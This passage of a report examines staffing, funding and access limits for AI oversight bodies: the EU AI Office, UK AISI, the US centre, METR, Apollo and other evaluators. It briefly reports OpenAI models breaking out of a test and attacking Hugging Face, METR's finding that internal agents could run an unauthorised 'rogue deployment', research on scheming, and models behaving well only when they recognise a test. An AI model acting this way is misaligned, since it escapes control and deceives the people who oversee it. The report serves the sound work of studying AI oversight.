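The Commission has singled out four serious risks from the most capable models: help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Thirty-eight people divided evenly among these risks would leave fewer than ten for each, even if nobody did management or legal work. Expanding the team to 160 would provide 40 for each. Technical knowledge is also hard to replace with general regulatory experience. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that officials need to understand how developers train and deploy models to decide, for instance, how much computing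 power should trigger a rule.

The division does not show that 160 is the right number for the Office, because the number of staff it needs depends on how much of the law it is supposed to enforce actively. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and Touzet thinks the Office should concentrate its limited staff on them. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warns in Dagens PS against putting all the enforcement effort into cybersecurity and loss of control, because the law covers a wider range of risks. A small team can't fully follow both pieces of advice.

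Reaching 160 would also take faster hiring than the Office has managed so far. Going from 36 to 160 in about four years means adding 31 people a year. Between September 2025 and July 2026, all six units of the Office together grew by about 20 people, a rate of about 24 a year.

### Why posts in Brussels stay empty

Transformer's September 2025 article gives the fullest account of the Office's hiring problems. They are easiest to understand in the order a potential recruit would meet them.

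Commission staff have to be EU citizens, so a British or American evaluator can't apply. The Commission also faces pressure to balance its staff across the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any written rule requires this and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. Even an informal preference can slow hiring when a unit has only a few posts to fill and the best candidates come from the same two or three countries.

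Few of the remaining candidates live near Brussels. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that the pool of European AI talent was "very small" and that many had left for better-paid jobs in the United States. Others preferred cities with large AI communities, such as London, Paris or Amsterdam.

Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from transformative technology. The strongest applicants probably drop out first, since they get other offers soonest.

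The EU AI Office has advertised salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1m a year, and the Commission can't do much to compete because its pay scales are rigid.

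Each of these obstacles reduces the number of candidates left by the others. Suppose that half of 100 qualified people are EU citizens, that a third of those citizens would live in Brussels, and that half of that third are still available by the time an offer arrives. About eight people remain before pay is considered. The shares are invented, but they show why better salaries alone might achieve little. If the Commission raised pay enough to double the number who accept, it would still be choosing from the same eight. A faster procedure or a wider citizenship rule would enlarge the group.

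None of Transformer's sources listed security clearance as a cause, although work on classified threats could narrow the field further.

Senior posts have been especially slow to fill. tportal reports that the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, stood in. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who had worked on telecoms policy and mobile roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. An internal appointment after a year and a half suggests that outside candidates were scarce, though the Commission may have wanted someone who knew its procedures. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty nine months later.

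The unit has had some success in hiring. Its first recruit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and it also hired Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. The vacancies clearly made its work harder, but it still published its code of practice, its main task that year, in the summer of 2025, when it had no permanent head.

### What Britain did differently

UK AISI reached 250 staff less than two years after its launch. Its most obvious difference from the EU is higher pay. Staff outside the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to the New York Times. That is roughly 60% more than the top of the range in the EU's job advertisements, although low tax in Brussels makes the gap in take-home pay smaller.

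Pay can't be the whole explanation, however. A researcher with a $1m offer from a company would give up more than $800,000 a year by going to London and about $880,000 by going to Brussels, so the difference between the two governments would seem small. Many of UK AISI's staff have turned down packages worth millions, and some describe their time there as a "tour of duty". They seem to have come mainly for the work. British pay may matter more to academics and younger researchers, whose other options pay less.

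Britain also recruits from a much larger pool. The institute tells applicants that it can take people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Xander Davies, who leads the red team that tries to break models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who joined after Harvard. An American without an EU passport could not have taken a similar job at the AI Office. Being in London also helps the institute recruit, because the city is already one of the places where European AI researchers choose to live.

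The government deliberately kept the new body free of much of the usual bureaucracy. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared it to "great startups within government" when he spoke to Transformer. Early senior recruits included Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Hiring well-known researchers makes it easier to attract others.

The institute's narrower job probably helped it hire too. Uuk told Transformer that UK AISI's staff may be able to work entirely on advanced models, whereas the AI Office is part of a regulatory system. By Transformer's count, the Office has well over 100 responsibilities. A researcher who wants to run experiments may prefer an institute that does little else. Some of Britain's hiring advantage may therefore come from having no law to enforce, and that advantage could shrink if Parliament gave UK AISI regulatory duties.

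The AI Office and UK AISI compete for staff. At least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, while Grosse-Holz had moved from UK AISI to the AI Office. Two departures would be a noticeable loss for a unit of about 40 people, but Transformer does not say whether they came from that unit.

Besides costing £66m a year, Britain's approach has other drawbacks. People who join temporarily are likely to leave after a few years and take their knowledge of the institute's methods with them. Hiring from AI companies also creates conflicts of interest. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, a decision he called "expensive". Selling shares deals with the financial interest, but staff may still have friends at the companies whose models they test, or hope to work there again. Refusing to hire such people would avoid these conflicts, but the government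 would lose many of the best-qualified testers.

UK AISI also relies on a few people to do several jobs each. Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, at the same time. This gave the institute's work a direct route to the top of government, but it must have taken time she could have spent on research.

### Applying the bottleneck test

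In the EU, the evidence for 2025 suggests that hiring was the constraint. The AI Office had open posts but fell short of its own recruitment plan, while UK AISI was growing quickly with staff from a partly overlapping pool. The Office also worked around the shortage, which Santos and Hani describe as one sign of a binding constraint. It relied on national experts and contract staff from the start, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department to which the Office belongs.

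By mid-2026 the number of approved posts may also have started to limit staffing, since the Commission asked for 38 more. Funding those posts will help only if the Office can fill them, which would take more than a year and a half at its recent rate of about 24 extra people a year.

The workload is also growing. On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers about safety, security and outside evaluations. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Judging the replies takes much more work than sending the requests, so a shortage of experts would show up as a delay between the companies' answers and the Commission's decisions.

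Slow enforcement could have causes other than a shortage of staff. Uuk's newsletter cites a New York Times finding that the commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more heavily, because they feared the economic cost if other countries did not follow. The newsletter also points to a gap in the AI Act, which generally exempts tests that developers run before releasing a model. This left it unclear whether the Office, even with a staff of 160, could act when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models.

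More money looks like the obvious way to strengthen the US centre. It has the smallest budget of the three, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". He linked money to hiring, because people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill that would double the centre's budget to $20m, thinks it needs about $100m a year.

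Yet in 2026 unstable leadership seems to have held the centre back more than a lack of money did. The centre had $10m in each of three successive years, but in the third its leadership changed and it stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems. Associated Press reports that staff left and that the centre had no permanent director. In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A larger budget could pay for more testers, but they would still need someone to approve their work and permission to publish it. The centre probably lacks stable leadership even for the testing it already does, as well as the money to do as much as Congress expects.

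UK AISI's most visible problems in 2026 were the pause in its riskiest cyber tests and the model that Anthropic reportedly withheld. Both had little to do with the size of its staff, which already includes about 90 technical people. More money can pay for a more secure place to run tests but can't compel a company to hand over a model. The New York Times notes that recruitment is still difficult, so extra staff would probably be useful.

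The extra £120m should provide a better test of whether UK AISI has been limited by money and staff or by access to models. If it examines many more models while developers give it the same access as before, money or staff had been the limit. If spending rises but the number of models does not, access was the more likely limit, although the institute might also have chosen to study each model in more depth.

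## Research groups, testers and policy organisations outside government

Philanthropic funders gave about $566m to AI safety work in 2025, more than five times what Britain and the United States together spend on their institutes in a year. Their plans for 2026 total about $1.85bn. Some nonprofits can now pay more than governments, but they are also short of experienced people, and in 2026 AI companies and state legislatures began to ask much more of these nonprofits.

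### Researchers, evaluators and policy groups

The largest grants have gone to technical research groups. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, works on AI control, or preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. In November 2025 it received $36.6m from Coefficient Giving, renamed from Open Philanthropy that month, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Less than a year later, Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70m for Redwood over two years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

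The same post mentions Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160m for a new organisation called Resolution. Led by Geoffrey Irving, one of UK AISI's early senior recruits, Resolution will do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The grant almost equals the extra £120m ($161m) the British government promised UK AISI in October. Epoch AI will get $68m over three years and is roughly tripling its capacity. FAR.AI, another technical group, raised over $30m from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

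Third-party evaluators have few staff. METR had about 30 people in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and fewer than 50 in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In August METR announced that donors had committed about $71m over six months, compared with $13.6m in contributions in all of 2024. Commitments can cover several years, so METR's yearly income may have grown less than these figures suggest.

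Though METR is a small group, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

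Other evaluators are businesses. In January Apollo Research (2026) announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can take money from investors but also has a public purpose. Apollo tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions, and it expected demand for this work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It is also building a separate product arm, starting with tools for monitoring AI coding agents. Vals AI, which tests models on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40m funding round in August.

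These groups overlap in their staff and their work. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack. By November, METR listed him among its technical staff.

Several policy organisations are expanding in Washington. GovAI, which does research for decision-makers, hosted cohorts in Washington and London for the first time in 2025 and planned a larger presence in Washington. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research planned to open an office there in June 2026, partly to work on what scheming by AI models means for government procurement and national security. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed independent verification organisations in 2025 and then helped draft language for a federal bill that includes them.

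European policy work has fewer large backers. One is the Astralis Foundation, a British funder with a Swedish sister foundation, which considers the field's capacity in Europe neglected. It supports the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

### Where the money comes from

Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, estimates how much each major funder gives to AI safety. The totals and shares below come from adding up its figures.

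| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32m | About $138m |
| Total | About $566m | About $1,852m |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

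These totals are rough, partly because some money appears twice. For example, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. The totals also depend on definitions. Coefficient says it committed $351m in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them). Using that figure would lower its 2025 share only slightly, to 69%.

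The fall to 54% in 2026 is much less certain, because it depends on other funders carrying out their plans. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130m in grants for "AI resilience", but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Without the foundation's expected $250m, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also funds $29m of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, so the field depends on him a little more than Coefficient's share suggests. But Coefficient directed over $200m from other donors across all its causes in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

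Government research grants are much smaller. UK AISI's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27m (about $36m), less than a tenth of what Coefficient gave in 2025. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies. In the United States, AI Forge offers universities about $1.5m each for a year's research on subjects such as interpretability and control. Two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run it with help from the US centre. Nvidia has promised British researchers $250m worth of computing over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents, though they can't use it for salaries.

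### Whether one large funder narrows the agenda

A group that Coefficient turns down has few other places to ask for a grant of the same size. Coefficient finds most projects through its own research rather than applications, so an idea its staff have not thought of may never reach them. It also avoids some broad categories of project because of how they could affect its position. Researchers who know this have a reason to choose topics they expect Coefficient to like.

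Smaller funders have similar limits. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's administrators did not take forward some applications that its evaluators had recommended. The administrators do not want to support work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI, a policy that could exclude some campaigners.

Coefficient's staff usually give a different reason for the gaps, a shortage of staff time. Jake Mendel, who makes technical safety grants there, has written that when Coefficient isn't doing something people wish it would, the reason is often that nobody has had time to think about it. The organisation also names staff time as the main limit on its impact. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grant teams, so to give away $1bn in a year, each person would have to handle about $23m.

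A shortage of grantmakers can narrow the agenda, because one large grant to a familiar organisation takes less time to make than fifty small ones to strangers. Coefficient made most of its grants of over $20m for global catastrophic risks in 2026. In September it handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, which had made 1,276 grants by November, averaging about $7,200. Small projects therefore have somewhere to apply, although BlueDot gets much of its money from Coefficient.

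If Coefficient leaves out neglected topics because its staff lack time, it should begin to fund them as it hires. If it still leaves out the same topics after its team has grown, concern about its position is the more likely reason.

Critics have also asked whether grantmakers who have never worked in advocacy can judge political projects. One grantmaker in AI governance replied that advocates learn less from experience than people expect, because they rarely find out which of their actions worked and often disagree about it. That is a reasonable defence of hiring grantmakers without that experience, but it also strengthens the case against concentrated funding, because if nobody can tell in advance which political strategy will work, several funders with different views are safer than one.

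Other funders have different views. Jaan Tallinn, who founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund and pays for much of its giving, wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, while Macroscopic supports work on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between them. Their budgets are much smaller than Coefficient's.

New donors might reduce the dependence on Coefficient but create a dependence on AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Only part of that would go to safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future funding, bases its main result on just two sources: the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. In the most optimistic scenario, the foundation provides about 57% of the money.

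TNW argues that this would tie the budget for checking AI companies to the value of those companies, so a crash would cut that budget just when checks seemed more necessary. The link may already exist to some extent, because Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, builds advanced models.

Berger answers that philanthropy can act before governments are ready and that companies should not regulate themselves. Coefficient has also tried to remove its own financial interest: when it invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it normally gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. That keeps the value of those companies from affecting its judgement on policy, but it doesn't spread decisions across more funders.

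### Shortages by role and seniority

Money is no longer the main limit for some of the best-known groups. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that it could fund researchers but had trouble finding them, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR then had around 35 employees and offered up to $503,000 a year, more than two and a half times the top salary for UK AISI staff outside its senior leadership. The $71m in commitments could pay all 35 that maximum for four years, excluding computing and other costs.

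A high price and unspent money are two signs of a binding constraint, and this fits both. Yet METR credits "strong interest from candidates" for its recent hires, who include people from top PhD programmes. Both accounts can be true if many people apply but few can do the work without help.

Other employers describe the same pattern, though the shortage differs by role:

| Role | People available | What employers lack |
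|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers | Perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 finish research fellowships in 2026 | Time to supervise them |
| Research leads and managers | Few programmes train them | People who can run projects and guide others |
| Policy staff | Several hundred a year from 15 to 20 fellowships | Technical knowledge combined with policy skills; political experience |
| Operations staff | Often hundreds of applicants for a post | Senior managers who also know the field |
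| Information security staff | Very few specialist programmes | Experts for AI companies, regulators and other bodies |
| Grantmakers | About 30 to 60 worldwide | Experienced people willing to leave other work |

The field trains many junior researchers for its size. One year's graduates outnumber the roughly 600 technical FTEs in McAleese's 2025 count by more than three to one, even though many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Most graduates won't be able to find posts in the organisations he counted unless those organisations grow very quickly.

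John Teichman of MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed hiring managers and found that the shortage of senior researchers makes employers reluctant to hire juniors. Employers choose people who can already work independently, because nobody has time to teach the others. Progress in AI has also shifted demand towards experienced people. This makes the shortage hard to fix, since juniors become senior partly by working under someone who can correct their mistakes.

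Research managers could have a large effect for their number because each can make several junior colleagues productive. They do not have to be outstanding researchers. Few people train for the job, however, because fellowships mostly select for research skill and researchers have more status in the field than managers. A good head of operations can have a similar effect by making it possible to hire several researchers at once.

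Hiring is harder for policy groups in one respect, because many jobs require living in Washington or Brussels, and some public posts also require a particular citizenship or a security clearance. At least a few policy fellowships left places unfilled despite receiving plenty of applications. Suitable candidates may be scarce, but the fellowships could also have turned down suitable people, since even good hiring tests predict performance only moderately well.

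The evidence is weakest for policy jobs. The most detailed public survey of what employers want, by Sam Clarke, dates from 2023, when think tanks, nonprofits and AI companies mostly wanted people who could develop a research agenda. More recent evidence, much of it unpublished, points to a need for experienced political operators. For technical roles, MATS and a few other organisations that often write about hiring provide much of the information, so it may describe their part of the field better than the rest.

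### What placement rates measure

MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. Chris Clay compared several technical and governance programmes and reached a similar figure, though he gave several reasons to doubt it.

An 80% placement rate doesn't mean that the programme caused 80% of its graduates to enter the field. The rate may also be too high, because surveys can miss people who left the field. Suppose 100 people finish a programme, 70 answer a survey, and 56 of those 70 (80%) work on AI safety. If only half of the 30 who did not answer do such work, the real rate is 71%.

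Selection matters more, because a programme that rejects nearly all its applicants admits people who would probably have done well without it. If 50 of those 71 would have found a job in the field anyway, the programme added 21 people, about a quarter of what the reported rate seems to show. Even these 21 may have taken posts that other qualified applicants would have filled, which is quite likely when employers can supervise only a few juniors.

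The numbers in this example are invented, and the real effect could be larger. MATS's own 2024 report points to a considerable effect on people's careers. Comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed a place would give better evidence, because the two groups should be similar in ability and motivation. Programmes could also report how many graduates have senior jobs a few years later, since employers find those jobs hardest to fill.

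### Demand for auditors

The shortage of experienced people became more serious in September 2026, when AI companies promised to let in more outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same promise. At the end of the month, six companies signed a White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI.

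Companies can drop voluntary promises, but state laws are creating demand for AI audits that will last longer. Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. In California, the new SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the new AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards independent verification organisations. In Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which would use these organisations nationally. Under Fathom's plan, the government would license them to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria.

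So far the companies have mostly turned to the same few groups. OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a research nonprofit) and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Anthropic gave six METR researchers nearly the same access as its own employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has also brought in Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

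Placing a permanent team of six at each company that signed the accord would take 36 people, about as many as METR employed when Barnes described its hiring problems. Shorter assessments also take a lot of work. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work, to examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this.

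If OpenAI's other three assessors used teams of the same size, one round would take eight person-years. Repeating it every year at all six companies would take 48 person-years annually, equivalent to roughly the entire staff of METR. Nvidia might need less attention than OpenAI, so this is probably an upper estimate for the six. But state laws could also cover companies that did not sign.

The number of auditors needed depends heavily on what an audit must establish. Checking whether a company followed its written safety procedures is closer to ordinary auditing, and large accounting and consulting firms could supply many of the staff. Finding out whether a model behaves deceptively takes specialists, who are much rarer. If the annual audits in Illinois stay close to procedures, there may be enough auditors by 2028. If a law required auditors to judge the models themselves, they would need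 many more experienced researchers than METR or Apollo can spare.

Evaluators also need money for computing. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) reports that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to test on one benchmark, ExploitBench. Building and maintaining the test systems adds engineering costs. More auditors will not produce many more audits unless someone also pays for the computing, which developers can provide most easily.

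### When the developer pays or chooses

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators have to ask whether an unfavourable report would make their business "dry up". Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, warns that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the big companies for revenue and so have a reason to start "rubber-stamping".

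Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for Faculty's work. Anthropic said this was necessary because the work was urgent and there was no settled system for funding evaluators, but that in the long term the money should come from a shared fund or from governments. Apollo has a related conflict of interest, even when a company does not pay for a particular assessment. It plans to sell monitoring tools to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, so the companies it assesses could also become its customers. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of Apollo and its funders and can put its mission first.

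METR refuses payment from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. Part of its income comes from governments, including a contract with the EU AI Office. The companies do give METR free use of their models. This is less of a temptation than cash, because METR needs it only for its research and tests, but losing it would make those tests much more expensive.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that refusing payment does not make METR independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it were held to the rules for financial auditors. He also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority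 at any time.

The criticism of METR's authority is stronger than the criticism of its social ties. In such a small field, an evaluator with no friends at any leading company might well have too little experience to do the work, and disclosure at least lets readers judge the risk. But Anthropic could end the arrangement however honest METR is. Amodei compared his plan to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

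A shared fund would stop auditors from depending on one company's payments. UK AISI's Alignment Project already pools money from AI companies and philanthropies for research, and a similar fund could pay for audits. Even with such a fund, licensed audit firms would have a reason to compete by being lenient if developers could choose among them. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditors, but it would need enough qualified firms to choose from.

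## Access to models and the quality of the tests

How much an evaluator can learn about a model depends on how much access the developer gives. The public can only send requests to the finished product, while METR's six researchers at Anthropic have nearly the same access as employees. Britain and the United States have to ask developers for access, whereas the EU can demand it. Even evaluators with very good access now have few tasks hard enough to show where the best models fail.

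### What each level of access can show

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator uses the public interface as any customer would. This can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, since one successful attack proves that the model can carry it out. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't, because safeguards may have blocked them. If a model can complete an attack in 60% of attempts but its safeguards block nine attempts in ten, the evaluator would see a success rate of 6%, the same as for a far weaker model with no safeguards.

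With the safeguards switched off, the evaluator would see the full 60%. This is the figure that matters if criminals steal the model or get around its safeguards. Comparing the two rates also shows how well the safeguards work. UK AISI ran its Zero Energy test without the usual safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

Many models generate reasoning text before they answer, and evaluators can use it to help explain a test result. A model may behave well only because it has recognised the test, and evaluators can sometimes see this in its reasoning. Reasoning with no sign of recognition is weaker evidence that the model did not recognise the test, because the written reasoning does not always match what produced the answer.

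Internal documents contain information that no test of a model can reveal, such as how the company trained it, what went wrong in earlier tests and who monitors the company's own AI agents. To judge whether agents could hide a rogue deployment from an investigation, METR needed information about the companies as well as their models.

Evaluators have the most freedom when they have a model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training. An institute with a copy can run the model on its own computers, study its internal workings and train it further to bring out hidden abilities. Holding a closed model's weights also makes the institute a target for thieves.

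Deeper access is most useful for behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary tests. If an evaluator sees no sabotage in *n* independent runs, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs the rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million uses. Reasoning records or the model's internals may show a tendency that 300 runs would miss, although methods for reading the internals are still unreliable.

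Evaluators can answer many questions without the highest level of access. To measure whether a model can break into a network, they need the safeguards off and enough computing time, but not the model's weights.

### Voluntary access in Britain and the United States

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it limited access to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. UK AISI tested the model under a voluntary arrangement and reported its findings within six days of the announcement. Six days is very little time to negotiate access and design tests, so the institute had probably done both beforehand.

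UK AISI could also compare Mythos with earlier models on its existing cyber tasks, which include web exploits and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Before Mythos, the institute estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above that trend, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

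The European Commission was much less successful with the same model. It had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A spokesman would not say whether the Commission had asked for access. OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative, but the Commission had not yet decided which of its bodies would use it. Before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had later offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

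UK AISI, which had no legal powers, got the model before a future regulator did. The institute had more technical staff and more testing experience, which would make it a more useful partner. A company may also feel safer showing a dangerous model to a body that can't fine it.

In September, Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from UK AISI, which showed the weakness of this arrangement. Companies can choose what to share, so they may hold back the models that most need an outside test. The models an institute tests may then be safer, on average, than the ones it never sees.

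Government review of advanced models before their release is also voluntary in the United States. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which sets up the review, explicitly gives agencies no authority to require a licence or advance approval. Under the order, agencies must develop a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk. Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in *AI*, a monthly briefing on American policy, point out that the order also affects organisations that run critical infrastructure or rely on it.

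Thirty days is long enough for many automated tests, since the median Zero Energy run took GPT-6.2 Astra less than a day and an institute can run many copies at once. But it is a short time to recruit people for a trial and measure how much a model helps them, or to resolve a disagreement with the developer about what a result means.

### The Gottheimer–Lawler bill

Two members of the House, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 to make such reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to supply information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical,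 biological or radiological weapons.

The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This exception protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could lose its power over a release by running out of time.

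The NSA's workload depends on how many models and updates the rules cover. If developers submitted 24 a year, it would have about two reviews in progress at any time, or four if it always used the extension. Each review would need its own testers and computing power, and companies often release models close together, so the busiest weeks could require far more of both than an average week.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The bill would assign the testing to the NSA rather than the US centre, although the Commerce Department, which the centre is part of, would write the regulations. In mid-November the bill was still with two House committees.

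### What the EU can demand

The EU's powers come mainly from two articles of the AI Act. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check whether it is following the law. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

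Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can do so if the information from the developer is not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation. Before testing a model, the Office has to consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

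The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets rules for these tests that cover nearly every level of access. The Commission can ask for source code, model weights and the computers that host a model. It can inspect and change the system's internal state while the model is running. It can also ask for any access the company's employees have, and set minimum speeds so that a slow connection doesn't spoil the test.

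The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise, a developer could learn the questions and train its next model to do well on them. The rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It has to consider whether an expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, though such contracts do not automatically rule the expert out. The company under review can object to the choice. OpenAI has recently signed agreements with four of the best-known evaluators, so many of the people able to test its models may have recently worked with the company.

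The power to demand a model's weights is of little use without a safe place to run them. The European Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which draws on the German technology site Heise.

A company that refuses access or obstructs a test can be fined up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500m. A company with a turnover of €20bn could be fined up to €600m, a large sum that it could probably still afford if it chose to refuse.

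### The first information requests

The Commission first used Article 91 in August 2026, to send information requests to AI companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late. Mondaq may have taken that date from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, wrote that weekend. The Commission spoke about the requests again on 1 September, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

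Accounts also differ on which companies received which questions. Borak writes that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training. Mondaq applies that number only to the requests about copyright and training data. Virkkunen's account fits Mondaq's version better, because she said the questions about outside testing and monitoring went to "the biggest companies", according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a report in Portuguese.

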